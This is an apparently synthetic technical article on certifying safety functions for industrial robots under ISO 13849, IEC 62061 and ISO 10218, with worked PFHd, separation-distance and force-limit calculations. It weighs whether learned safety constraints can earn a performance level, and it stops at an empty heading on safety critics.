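# Learned safety constraints and certified safety layers for industrial robots

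## Safety functions and the integrity levels they must reach

An industrial robot is a reprogrammable arm with three or more axes that does factory work such as welding, gluing or moving parts. It is often strong and fast enough to injure a person, so factories traditionally put it behind a fence. In many cells, workers and robots now share the same space, and the control system has to provide the protection that the fence used to give.

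Engineers protect against robot accidents in two ways. Machine builders install safety functions, such as a stop that triggers when someone steps through a light beam, and back each one with a calculated failure rate and a documented development process. An independent assessor can check both against a published standard and certify the result. Researchers who train robots by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that score well, often train the protection too. A model learns from simulated accidents which motions are dangerous, and the controller then avoids them. Whether learned protection could ever be certified, or must always work above an independent certified layer, depends first on what a certificate covers.

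In one example, a robot arm lifts parts off a conveyor and sets them on a bench, where a worker finishes them by hand. There is no fence between the arm and the worker. The arm's controller learned the task in simulation and keeps learning on the real hardware, so its behaviour changes slightly over the months. The arm also has a learned constraint, a limit on its actions that a trained model computes. The model may be a safety critic, which estimates how likely a state and action are to lead to a failure, or a barrier function, which is non-negative on a chosen safe set of states and is used to keep the arm inside that set.

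### Hazards, safe states and two kinds of failure

A hazard is a potential source of harm. The main hazard here is the moving arm, which could strike the worker's head or pinch a hand against the bench. ISO 12100, the general standard on machine risk, sets the order in which a designer deals with hazards: inherently safe design first (a lighter arm, no pinch points), then safeguards, then warnings and instructions. A safeguard that relies on the control system involves a safety function, which is intended to reach or keep a safe state when a specific hazardous event threatens. In a safe state, the hazard can no longer hurt anyone. For an arm on a fixed base, the safe state is standstill, with the drives off and the brakes on. Engineers call such a machine fail-passive because cutting the power is enough to reach that state.

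A safety function has a defined start and end. In ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems* (2023), known to machine builders as ISO 13849-1, the safety-related part of a control system begins where the safety-related input arises, for instance at the roller of a position switch, and ends at the output of the power control elements, for instance the main contacts of a contactor (a heavy relay that switches motor power). The program that decides where the robot arm should go next normally lies outside those limits.

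The safety function has to be written down before anyone designs the circuit. *Safety of machinery* (2022), a guide from the German electrical and digital industry association ZVEI, lists what this specification should contain, including the triggering event, the response, the operating mode, the response time and the behaviour when the power fails. For the example arm, an entry might state that in automatic mode, when anything interrupts the light curtain on the worker's side, the arm comes to a standstill within 0.3 seconds and stays there until the worker presses reset. ZVEI ranks the specification as the most important document because an error in it carries through into all later work.

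Safety functions can fail through random hardware failures or systematic failures. In a random hardware failure, a part breaks at an unpredictable time, for example when contacts weld together or a transistor shorts, but the failure rate over thousands of identical parts is steady enough to measure. A systematic failure comes from the specification, the design or the training, and it recurs whenever its conditions recur. If a programmer typed "greater than" where the specification had "less than", every unit has the fault and will fail on the same input. The occupational-safety institute of the German Social Accident Insurance (IFA, 2017) classes dimensioning faults, logical faults and software faults as systematic, and attributes a large proportion of systematic failures to software.

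Learned constraints fail the same way. Suppose a model was trained on simulated workers who always stood upright, and it therefore misjudges a real worker who kneels to pick up a dropped part. It will misjudge the next kneeling worker too, and so will every copy of the model in other cells.

### The family of standards

IEC 61508, the parent standard, covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry and grades them by Safety Integrity Level (SIL). IEC 62061 applies it to machinery. ISO 13849 has much the same scope as IEC 62061 but uses a different method and grades by Performance Level (PL), from a to e. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, with Part 1 for the robot's manufacturer and Part 2 for the integrator who builds the robot into a working cell. ISO 10218 is a "type-C" standard, meaning one for a single kind of machine, so it takes precedence wherever it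 differs from the general standards. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, set limits on force, pressure and speed for robots that work among people, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated its content.

Most of that content went into Part 2. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), which is Part 1 of the new edition, explains in its introduction that this is because collaboration between people and robots depends on the application, not the robot alone. It therefore no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". An arm may be safe with an empty gripper but dangerous when it holds a sheet of metal, so the integrator has to assess the arm and the sheet together.

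A machine builder may work to either ISO 13849 or IEC 62061. The two standards bodies tried for some years to merge them, but the committee dropped the merger in October 2015. IFA describes an international survey during that effort in which 90% of the 715 respondents used ISO 13849-1. IEC 62061 leaves the requirements for the internal design of complex programmable devices, such as a safety controller with its own microprocessor, to IEC 61508.

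### What the levels mean in failures per hour

Both grading schemes rest on one quantity, PFHd: the average frequency of dangerous failures of a safety function, per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to act. A fault that halts the arm for no reason costs production and does not count. ZVEI gives these bands:

| Performance Level | PFHd (dangerous failures per hour) | Corresponding SIL |
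|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

The limits are 10⁻⁵ for SIL 1, 10⁻⁶ for SIL 2 and 10⁻⁷ for SIL 3. IEC 61508 also defines SIL 4, but machinery does not use it. ZVEI's conversion table lists no SIL for PL b, whereas the robot standard accepts either PL b or SIL 1.

A rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour is one dangerous failure in ten million hours, or about 1,140 years of continuous running. No machine lasts that long, so the rate is meaningful only across a fleet. In a fleet of 10,000 cells that each run 6,000 hours a year, a safety function at 10⁻⁶ per hour, the weak end of PL d, would fail dangerously about 60 times a year, and one at 10⁻⁷ about six times. Most of those failures would hurt nobody, since a worker would also have to be in the arm's way before someone found the fault.

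PFHd suits functions that have to act often, such as the light curtain beside the example arm, which may trip many times in a shift. For functions that act no more than about once a year, as in some process plants, IEC 61508 uses the probability of failure on each demand instead.

### The levels that robots need

ISO 13849-1 uses a decision tree to determine the performance level (PL) a safety function must reach for a given risk. Its three branches are whether the injury would be irreversible, whether the worker is in the danger zone often or for long, and whether the worker could still get out of the way. ZVEI sets the threshold for exposure at a twentieth of the operating time, or one entry every 15 minutes. Avoidance now has a scoring table with five factors, and a single worst mark decides the result. One way to get that mark is a machine part that moves at more than about 1,000 millimetres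 per second and leaves the worker less than a second to react. An arm at that speed, beside a worker who reaches in every few minutes, gets the worst answer on all three branches and therefore requires PL e.

For robots, however, the tree is only a fallback, because ISO 10218 sets its own levels. The 2011 edition required PL d with a two-channel architecture, or the SIL equivalent, for every industrial robot. The 2025 edition divides robots into two classes. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), which compares the two editions clause by clause, limits Class I to robots with a manipulator mass of at most 10 kilograms, a force of at most 50 newtons and a speed of at most 250 millimetres per second. Every other robot is Class II. Safety functions must reach PL b or SIL 1 in Class I robots, and PL d or SIL 2 in Class II robots.

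Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, report the same limits and levels from the final draft. They add that a Class I robot must meet all three limits at once, and that the mass limit covers only the moving parts, not the fixed base. The force limit is below the onset of pain for every body area that researchers at the University of Mainz tested. The class depends on the manipulator's maximum capability without any safety function. The arm in the example can move faster than 250 millimetres per second, so it is Class II. Neither a software speed limit nor a learned constraint that had kept the arm below 200 millimetres per second for a year would change its class.

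Manufacturers of Class II robots also now have more ways to reach PL d. Besides the old two-channel design, they may use any design at PL d or SIL 2 whose failure rate is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Ferraro and colleagues point out that this allows a single channel with regular automatic tests.

Part 2 sets a default level for each safety function. *The new standards for industrial robots*, an IBF Solutions article by Matthias Umbreit, a member of the ISO robotics committee, reproduces part of the table. The protective stop, which a light curtain or similar device triggers, has a default of PL d or SIL 2. So do the enabling function (a switch that a person must hold while working close to the robot) and the reduced-speed limit of 250 millimetres per second. The emergency stop needs only PL c or SIL 1 because it works only if somebody presses it, and engineers treat it as a supplement to the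 main protection. An integrator may depart from a default after a fuller risk assessment, but this requires extra documentation.

### How a design earns its level

In ISO 13849 the hardware side of a PL has four ingredients. Architecture comes first, and the standard sorts it into five categories. IFA's overview of them comes down to this:

| Category | What a single fault does | Component reliability | Diagnostic coverage |
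|---|---|---|---|
| B | Can disable the function | Low to medium | None |
| 1 | Can disable the function, but well-tried components make a fault less likely | High | None |
| 2 | Can disable the function until the next test finds it | Low to high | Low to medium |
| 3 | Does not disable the function | Low to high | Low to medium |
| 4 | Does not disable the function, even if undetected faults accumulate | High | High |

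Component reliability enters as the mean time to dangerous failure, MTTFd. For electronics the designer starts from a failure rate, preferably the manufacturer's. Parts that wear out need a detour through the number of operations. The manufacturer states B10d, the number of switching cycles after which 10% of a sample have failed dangerously, and with n cycles a year the formula is

MTTFd = B10d / (0.1 × n).

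A contactor with a B10d of one million cycles that switches 5,000 times a year has a mean time to dangerous failure of 2,000 years, and doubling the switching rate halves that time.

For most architectures, ISO 13849 caps the mean time to dangerous failure used in the calculation at 100 years per channel, however good the parts. This is 876,000 hours, so a single channel without tests has a calculated dangerous failure rate of at least 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is PL c at best. Ferraro and colleagues give the same ceiling for Category 1. To reach PL d, the designer has to add tests, a second channel or both.

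Diagnostic coverage is the fraction of dangerous failures that the tests detect. A bare contactor has none. Coverage rises to 99% if the contactor has an auxiliary contact rigidly linked to the main contacts and the safety controller compares that contact with its last command. If the last command was "open" and the auxiliary contact still reads "closed", the main contacts have welded, and the controller can block a restart.

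A second channel helps only to the extent that the two channels fail independently. Dirt, heat or a short circuit can disable both at once, which is called a common-cause failure. Under ISO 13849, the designer scores countermeasures such as physical separation of the channels, and Categories 2, 3 and 4 require at least 65 of 100 points. IEC 62061 uses a factor, β, for the share of dangerous failures that affect both channels. If β is 10% and each channel fails at 10⁻⁶ per hour, common causes alone give a joint failure rate of about 10⁻⁷ per hour, before accounting for diagnostics. The second channel therefore reduces the failure rate about tenfold, far less than it would without common causes.

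These calculations cover only random hardware failure. They do not account for mistakes such as an inverted comparison in the code or a misplaced light curtain. According to ZVEI, software failures have systematic causes and do not come from components that break at random. The standards address them by requiring a rigorous development process. Designers follow a fixed sequence in which each specification stage has a matching test stage, and safety software must be readable, understandable, testable and maintainable. Under IEC 62061, nobody may verify their own work at any SIL, and the requirements become stricter as the level rises. ISO 13849-1 has a clause and an annex on systematic failure, and the 2023 edition adds another annex on avoiding it in software.

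A PL therefore combines the probability of dangerous hardware failure per hour (PFHd) with evidence about the design, and an assessor needs both. A safety controller with excellent hardware and a low PFHd still does not reach PL e if its code is carelessly written.

### An emergency stop worked through

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a complete calculation from a Siemens application example. The example is a conventional machine, which the paper compares with a walking robot. When someone presses the emergency-stop button, a fail-safe controller evaluates the signal and two contactors cut the power. The calculation divides this chain into three subsystems.

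| Subsystem | Hardware | PFHd by ISO 13849-1 | PFHd by IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency-stop device | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation | Fail-safe controller with its input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | Two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ (PL e) | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ (SIL 3) |

The evaluation figure is the sum of 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the processor and its safe communication, 1 × 10⁻⁹ for the input module and 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the output module. The button and the contactors are both Category 4 with diagnostic coverage of at least 99%. The button's coverage comes from the input module, which compares the two signals it receives, and the contactors' coverage comes from redundant switch-off and monitoring of the result.

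The three rates can be added because the stop fails if any one subsystem fails, and the chance of two failing at once is negligible for events this rare. The sum is about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years of running, which is about 7% of what PL e allows. Two-thirds of the sum comes from the electronics in the middle.

The rates in the two columns are engineering estimates with a large margin, suitable only for choosing a band. For the same pair of contactors, IEC 62061 gives a rate five times as high as ISO 13849-1, and for the button a rate several times lower, though the top grade results in every case. The rates also apply only to these particular components, and Ding and colleagues note that a real cell needs a fresh calculation from the failure data of its own devices.

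When an integrator knows the PL of each subsystem but not its PFHd, ISO 13849-1 provides a rule of thumb based on the lowest PL in the chain. Ferraro and colleagues apply it to a Class I robot whose protective stop reaches PL b, in series with a gripper whose stop reaches PL c. The combined function reaches PL b at most. Only improving the robot's protective stop would raise that limit.

### The row for a neural network

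Suppose the integrator of the example cell wants the learned constraint to do the evaluating. A neural network estimates the danger to the worker from camera images and the arm's joint positions, and opens the same two contactors when the estimate gets too high. The contactors' row in the table stays the same, which leaves the question of what to enter for the network in the row above.

One candidate is the failure rate of the processor that runs the network. For safety-rated hardware, an engineer could calculate this rate by the usual method, and it might well be as low as 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. But it would cover only hardware faults. The network's weights are stored numbers that do not wear out, so if they produce a wrong output for a kneeling worker, that error was present at delivery and occurs even when the processor works perfectly.

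Another candidate is the error rate on a test set. If the network made ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, and its errors were independent and all dangerous, the 10⁻⁶ per hour at the edge of PL d would allow one error in 36 billion decisions. But the network's errors cluster. A worker who kneels for five seconds can produce fifty in a row, while an isolated error that the next image corrects may do no harm. How often the clusters occur depends on how often people kneel in that particular cell. The test-set error rate therefore carries over to another factory only where the images are similar, whereas a contactor's failure rate carries over given the load and the number of cycles.

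The other components of a PL are similarly hard to establish for the network. A controller can detect a welded contactor by comparing the contactor's state with its own last command, but there is no such reference for checking the network's output. If the integrator had a dependable signal for whether the worker was in danger, that signal could operate the contactors directly. A second channel that runs a copy of the same network adds little, because it will make the same mistake on the same image. When machine builders use ordinary complex components in a safety role, ZVEI already advises against pairing two of the same kind, because doubts about design faults and fault detection often can't be adequately resolved. Two networks with different designs might do better, but they may well share the same blind spot if both were trained on the same simulated workers.

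The arm in the example also keeps learning. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the new robot standard has requirements for setting a safety function's parameters in software, with checks such as checksums and identifiers to confirm that the values are the intended ones. A speed limit of 250 millimetres per second passes such a check every morning until an authorised person changes it, but weights that shift after each day's work would fail unless somebody approved each new set. It is hard to see what evidence could justify that approval overnight.

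The walking robot described by Ding and colleagues is a practical example of the empty row. A balancing program replaces the contactors, and because that program has no PFHd, no total can be calculated for the chain, however good the figures for the other components are. Ding and colleagues also consider a learned monitor that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely. They judge that it may reduce the risk but "does not by itself furnish a certifiable PFHD/DC argument" (DC is diagnostic coverage).

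Ordinary safety software has no failure rate of its own either. The 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the Siemens processor is a hardware figure, and assessors judge the code that runs on it by how rigorously it was developed. A network might in principle be assessed the same way, but it is much harder to review. A reviewer can trace a line of safety code to the requirement it implements and read the line to check that it is right, whereas nobody wrote the network's weights to a specification, and reading them reveals little about whether the network is right. Unless other evidence can replace that review, the PL d for the example arm's protective stop has to come from the light curtain, the safety controller and the contactors, whatever the learned constraint adds.

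## Certified limits on speed, separation and force

The light curtain, safety controller and contactors that produce the example arm's protective stop are part of a certified safety layer. This layer consists of the safety-rated sensors, logic and actuation that carry out the safety functions independently of the task controller. It compares a few measured values with fixed limits, without any model of the task, and slows or stops the arm when a value goes out of range. Engineers can measure how long the stop takes, so an assessor can test the whole chain without knowing how the arm learned to pick up parts.

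### Stopping and staying stopped

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

| Stop category | How the arm stops | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The drives lose power at once and the mechanical brakes do the work | Power off, brakes on |
| 1 | The motors brake the arm, then lose power | Power off, brakes on |
| 2 | The motors brake the arm and keep their power | Motors hold the arm in place |

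A category 0 stop depends on the fewest parts, since the contactors only have to open, but the arm may swing off its path as the brakes grip. In a category 1 stop the arm usually keeps to its path, but a faulty drive might fail to brake it. A timer in the safety controller can guard against this by cutting the power when it runs out, whether or not the arm has stopped. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1.

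A category 2 stop suits tasks where a worker reaches in every few minutes, because the arm can resume as soon as the hand is out. The motors are still live, so a stray command could move the arm while the hand is under it, and the safety layer has to check that the arm stays still. This function is called monitored standstill in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 and a safety-rated monitored stop in older documents.

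In the example cell, a hand interrupting a beam would cause the light curtain to switch off its two outputs. The safety controller then signals the drives to brake. Encoders on the joints measure where the arm stops, and the controller compares every later reading with that position. If a joint moves by more than a set fraction of a degree, the contactors open. An engineer can check this sequence by breaking the beam, timing the stop and then forcing a joint past its tolerance.

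The stopping time matters for nearly every other function. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition adds safety functions that keep stopping time and distance below set limits. For a robot without them, the manufacturer has to supply stopping data at 33, 66 and 100% of maximum speed, payload and extension. An outstretched arm with a heavy part generally takes longest to stop. A controller that keeps learning may come to use that posture more often, so the safety calculation has to use worst-case stopping data rather than typical values.

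### Limits on speed, position and force

To enforce a safety-rated speed limit, the safety controller calculates the tool's speed from the same encoders and stops the arm if that speed exceeds a stored value, such as 250 millimetres per second. The task controller has to keep the tool under the limit by itself. A learned controller that often exceeds the limit will halt production many times a day without endangering anyone.

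Position limits work similarly. The safety controller computes where the arm is and stops it at the edge of a permitted space. The limit has to allow for how far the arm travels before it comes to rest. An arm that moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.15 seconds to react and then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared travels another 0.35 metres. Hartmann and colleagues describe both fixed software limits and dynamic ones that can change with operating conditions.

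The placing of a light curtain also relies on a position limit. ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance from the curtain to the hazard, which Ding and colleagues write as

S = K × T + C.

K is the approach speed, 1,600 millimetres per second for a walking person and 2,000 for a reaching hand. T is the total stopping time. C is the distance a hand can pass through the beams before the curtain detects it, and equals 8 × (d − 14) millimetres for a curtain that detects objects of diameter d. If the example arm stops within 0.3 seconds and the curtain detects a 30-millimetre object, the required distance, K × T + C, is 728 millimetres for a reaching hand and 608 for a walking person. This distance is measured from the curtain to the nearest point the arm can reach. Without a certified position limit, a learned controller could find a new path that brings the arm closer to the curtain, which would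 invalidate the calculation.

To limit force, the safety controller uses torque sensors in the joints, or motor currents, to estimate how hard something is pushing back on the arm, and stops or retracts the arm if the force exceeds a threshold. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes early designs that stopped the robot in response to differences in motor current. The controller can react only after contact, when the first peak of the impact may already be over. Stopping or retracting the arm can prevent a long squeeze, but the force of the impact depends mostly on the arm's speed beforehand.

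### Speed and separation monitoring

Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) slows or stops the robot so that it can always halt before a person reaches it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) considers cells in which a horizontally mounted laser scanner monitors a protective field around the robot and a warning field around that. The robot runs at full speed while the warning field is clear. When a person enters the warning field, the robot's speed decreases linearly with distance as they approach. It reaches zero at the edge of the protective field, and the robot goes into a monitored stop.

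The size of these fields comes from the protective separation distance. ISO/TS 15066 writes it as a sum, which *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* reproduces:

S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr.

Sh is the distance the person covers before the robot stops, Sr is the distance the robot travels while the system reacts, and Ss is the robot's braking distance. C allows for body parts that enter the sensing field before the sensor responds. Zd and Zr cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. The robot's position error is usually about 0.1 millimetres, according to *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot*.

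For the example arm at 1 metre per second, the other inputs can come from a test of a controller built on a barrier function. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) assumes a person who walks at 1.6 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared and a single allowance of 0.25 metres. With these values, braking takes 1 / 2.5 = 0.4 seconds, and the whole stop takes 0.55 seconds including the reaction time.

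| Term | Calculation | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's travel until the arm stands still | 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.40) | 0.88 |
| Arm's travel during the reaction time | 1.0 × 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Arm's braking distance | 1.0² / (2 × 2.5) | 0.20 |
| Allowances | | 0.25 |
| Total | | 1.48 |

The worker's walking accounts for about 60% of the required separation, so stopping the arm faster reduces it by more than the short braking distance suggests. If the arm moved at 2 metres per second, the required separation would be 2.87 metres.

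The safety controller can also use the formula in reverse, to turn a measured distance d into a speed limit. With v_h for the person's speed, a for the deceleration and T for the reaction time, the rule that Parma and colleagues give for conventional SSM is equivalent to

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − v_h.

The formula permits the full speed of 1 metre per second at 1.48 metres and 0.56 metres per second at 1 metre. At 0.49 metres the arm must stand still. The curve flattens as distance increases, so a straight-line ramp from standstill at 0.49 metres to full speed at 1.48 metres never permits a higher speed than the formula. The simple two-field design is therefore slightly cautious, which is reasonable because an assessor can check the rule at a few points.

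Each input to a certified limit must be a worst-case value. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that ISO 13849-1 and IEC 61508 call for validated execution times that also allow for hardware faults. Suppose a vision system normally responds in 0.15 seconds but occasionally takes 0.30. If the worker and the arm approach each other at 2.6 metres per second, the slower response adds 0.39 metres to the required separation at all times, however rarely it occurs.

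The inputs to the distance calculation can also get worse with age. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes a robot with a required distance of about 1.90 metres. Its reaction time grows by 60 milliseconds, its deceleration falls to 1.2 metres per second squared, and the allowance for sensing error grows by 10 centimetres. The required distance rises to 2.86 metres, with weaker braking causing 0.70 metres of the increase. A robot still set to keep 2 metres away would be 0.86 metres too close. SSM therefore needs regular brake tests as well as a correct initial calculation.

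### Power and force limiting

Power and force limiting (PFL) permits contact but keeps it below set pain or injury thresholds. The contact model in ISO/TS 15066 treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which stands for the soft tissue. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the speed limit step by step. When the tissue is at its most compressed, both masses move at the same speed. The kinetic energy that has gone into the spring by then is ½μv², where v is the speed of approach and μ is the reduced mass:

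1/μ = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body.

A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal, with F at its permitted maximum, gives

v_max = F_max / √(μk).

The technical specification defines the robot's effective mass as the payload plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts. If the example arm has 16 kilograms of moving parts and carries 2 kilograms of gripper and workpiece, its effective mass is 10 kilograms. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the ISO/TS 15066 body values shown in the next table. The specification doubles the permitted force for contacts shorter than half a second, except on the skull, forehead and face.

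| | Hand or fingers | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted force, lasting contact | 140 N | 140 N |
| Tissue stiffness | 75 N/mm | 25 N/mm |
| Effective mass of the body part | 0.6 kg | 40 kg |
| Reduced mass with a 10 kg robot | 0.57 kg | 8.0 kg |
| Speed limit at 140 N | 0.68 m/s | 0.31 m/s |
| Speed limit at 280 N (brief contact) | 1.36 m/s | 0.63 m/s |
| Speed limit at 140 N if the body part cannot move | 0.16 m/s | 0.28 m/s |

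The arm may hit a free hand twice as fast as a chest because the hand is light and the arm knocks it aside. A hand lying on the bench cannot move away, so the arm's full 10 kilograms count, and the limit falls from 1.36 to 0.16 metres per second. The last row follows Zanella and colleagues, who treat a trapped body part as infinitely heavy. ISO/TS 15066 does not change the masses for that case and only does not allow the doubled force. For a trapped hand, this would permit 0.68 metres per second, about four times the 0.16 limit.

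The certified chain for PFL consists only of encoders, a speed threshold, a force threshold and a stop. The integrator then has to confirm the result with an instrument that stands in for the body part, since the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 makes such measurements part of validation. PFL makes the robot much slower. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* points out that most PFL designs assume contact is always possible and keep the robot slow even when nobody is near. Some researchers therefore have the robot switch to SSM when the person is far away.

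Much of the lost speed comes from not knowing which body part the robot might hit. Zanella and colleagues calculate that, without this information, a small Franka arm has to assume it could trap a person's face and keep to 0.10 metres per second. If it had reliable knowledge that it could hit only a less vulnerable part, such as an upper arm that is free to move, it could move more than ten times as fast. A camera and a neural network might supply that knowledge, but the speed limit would then depend on the network, and nobody has a figure for such a network's probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFHd).

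### Where the contact thresholds come from

Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a probe slowly against 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022), this study supports only the pressure limits for clamping by a fairly narrow surface. The limits for blunt contact and for impacts came from a survey of older literature, so Behrens and colleagues call them preliminary.

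Their own study aimed to replace the old limits. They tested 112 people at 28 places on the body, using a hand-cranked probe for pinching and a pendulum for impacts. They increased the pendulum's speed, usually by 0.05 metres per second at a time, until the person reported slight pain. Men's and women's results differed in some body regions, so the researchers fitted a statistical model from which a standards committee could choose a limit for a mixed workforce. Doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because of the nerves beside it. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition kept the old values in an annex that is informative rather than binding, whereas the SSM formula is in a binding annex.

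The specification's contact categories are also ambiguous. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) show in *ISO/TS 15066* that the categories depend partly on whether the body part can move away and partly on how long the force lasts. If a robot pins a hand against a table but retracts within a fraction of a second, the contact fits neither category properly. A UR10e arm may approach at 1.25 metres per second if the integrator treats this as an ordinary brief contact, but at only 0.28 metres per second if the integrator assumes the hand cannot move.

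Kirschner and colleagues then used an instrument to measure the forces from four commercial arms. They left out the faster setting for the hand because they expected forces above 500 newtons, the instrument's limit. Even at the slower speeds, where the model predicted 280 newtons, a Techman TM5 reached 427 at one position. For a person's back, the model mostly overestimated the force. A Franka arm produced at most 300 newtons where the model predicted 420. The force also changed with the arm's position, which the specification's simple mass formula does not account for.

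Other measurements suggest that the limits can be too strict when the robot has good hardware. In *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), a touch-sensitive padded cover wired to the emergency stop allowed 0.45 metres per second in a clamping test for which the formula gave a limit of 0.13. At one test position, the permissible speed was 0.45 metres per second with an immediate power cut, but no more than 0.35 with a controlled stop.

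The formula is thus good enough for planning a cell, but only measurements can show that the cell meets the limits. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 0.87 hours per contact point, and they estimate that three points and two body parts would take over five hours. They say the integrator has to repeat the measurements whenever the cell changes. This is awkward for an arm that keeps learning, because a new path can create a new place where the arm might pin a hand. A certified speed limit still holds on the new path, but nobody has measured the force there. The integrator can avoid this problem by using position limits to keep the arm within the region already measured, but that also restricts what the arm can learn.

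Researchers also disagree about whether pain is the right measure. Zanella and colleagues accept it as a cautious stand-in for injury, since pain normally begins well before injury does. Kirschner and colleagues object that a pain threshold gives little information about the severity of harm, which a risk assessment needs.

### What safety-rated sensors can detect

Light curtains and laser scanners each cover a single plane, but several newer products cover a volume. According to Motion and Mechatronics' *Robot Safety is Now 3D* (2026), Sonair's ADAR One, an ultrasonic sensor, detects people and objects in three dimensions and suits safety functions up to SIL 2 and PL d. *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* (Begg, 2026) describes it as the first of its kind to obtain certification.

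Safety radar has reached the same rating. The Dutch trade association FHI reports that Inxpect's 60-gigahertz sensors detect people through dust and smoke at SIL 2 and PL d, and that ISO 10218-2 now requires presence sensing wherever an operator inside the cell might be out of sight. A light curtain cannot meet that requirement because it detects people only as they cross it, so it would miss someone crouched behind a conveyor when a colleague presses reset. fortop's *Inxpect S202A-MC series* (2026) describes a newer model that lets an integrator define box-shaped zones up to 5 metres away and switch between as many as 16 arrangements of them.

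Allied Automation's *Approach automation with confidence in radar* claims that such radar detects a person's breathing and so prevents a restart while someone is standing still in the cell. However, Allied Automation sells the sensors, and the text calls SIL 2 the most advanced level in industry, although machinery also uses the higher SIL 3.

Complete systems are also coming onto the market. In June 2026, Sensory Robotics presented one certified by the testing company UL. Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* describes how the system slows an existing robot as a person approaches and stops it when they get too close. Parma and colleagues report that manufacturers have started to sell systems with certified real-time tracking of people, and they attribute this to a 2022 technical specification, IEC TS 61496-4-3.

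A PL d rating applies to the detection the manufacturer specifies, under the conditions it specifies. A 30-millimetre light curtain at PL d very rarely misses a 30-millimetre object, but a single finger can still pass between its beams. The integrator has to match the specification to the people and clothing in the cell, and to the obstacles that might hide somebody.

### Hazards outside these limits

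A scanner that monitors a plane near the floor can miss someone who leans in over it, and a box of parts can block its view. SSM also assumes that people walk. If the worker runs at 3 metres per second, the separation distance for the example arm rises from 1.48 to 2.25 metres. Zanella and colleagues point out that a person can run into a robot even after it has stopped.

The contact model does not hold for sharp tools and workpieces. A force of 140 newtons over one square centimetre is a firm push, but the same force on the edge of a metal sheet, with a twentieth of the contact area, produces twenty times the pressure. ISO/TS 15066 covers only blunt shapes and states that sharp contact should not happen. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026) tested edges on pig tissue as a substitute for human hands and found some cuts even at the lowest mass and speed tested. It derives energy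 limits for such contacts, but warns that they hold only for similar contact surfaces and do not fully exclude injury. In the example cell, covering the edges of the parts the arm carries would be safer than looking for a harmless speed.

A hot tool can burn a worker at any speed, even when it is stationary. If the arm carried a glue gun or a welding torch, a monitored stop would leave the hot tip where it was, possibly beside the worker's hand. Preventing burns requires a shield or enough distance.

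Loads are a separate hazard because the gripper may need power to hold them. Cutting the power makes the arm safe, but a suction gripper that loses its vacuum drops the part on anyone below. A gripper held closed by a spring avoids this. The 2025 edition has a longer section on grippers and tools than its predecessor, and a separate list of their hazards. It also requires the arm to hold a safe position when the power fails, so that it does not sink under its own weight. A walking robot, however, may fall over when it loses power.

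None of these functions protects the robot or the workpiece. If the example arm drives a casting into an empty bench at 0.15 metres per second, it breaks no speed limit, and the force limit may act only after the gripper has bent. A learned constraint that anticipates such collisions can save a good deal of money. It needs no Performance Level for this purpose, because its mistakes damage equipment, not people.

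## Learned safety constraints: critics and barrier functions

A learned constraint usually works as a filter between the task controller and the motors. Many times a second, the controller proposes an action, such as a small movement of each joint, and the filter passes it on, alters it or replaces it. Unlike a certified stop, which can only halt the arm, a filter may steer it around a worker's hand so that work continues. Most filters use a safety critic or a barrier function to determine which actions to let through.

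### Safety critics

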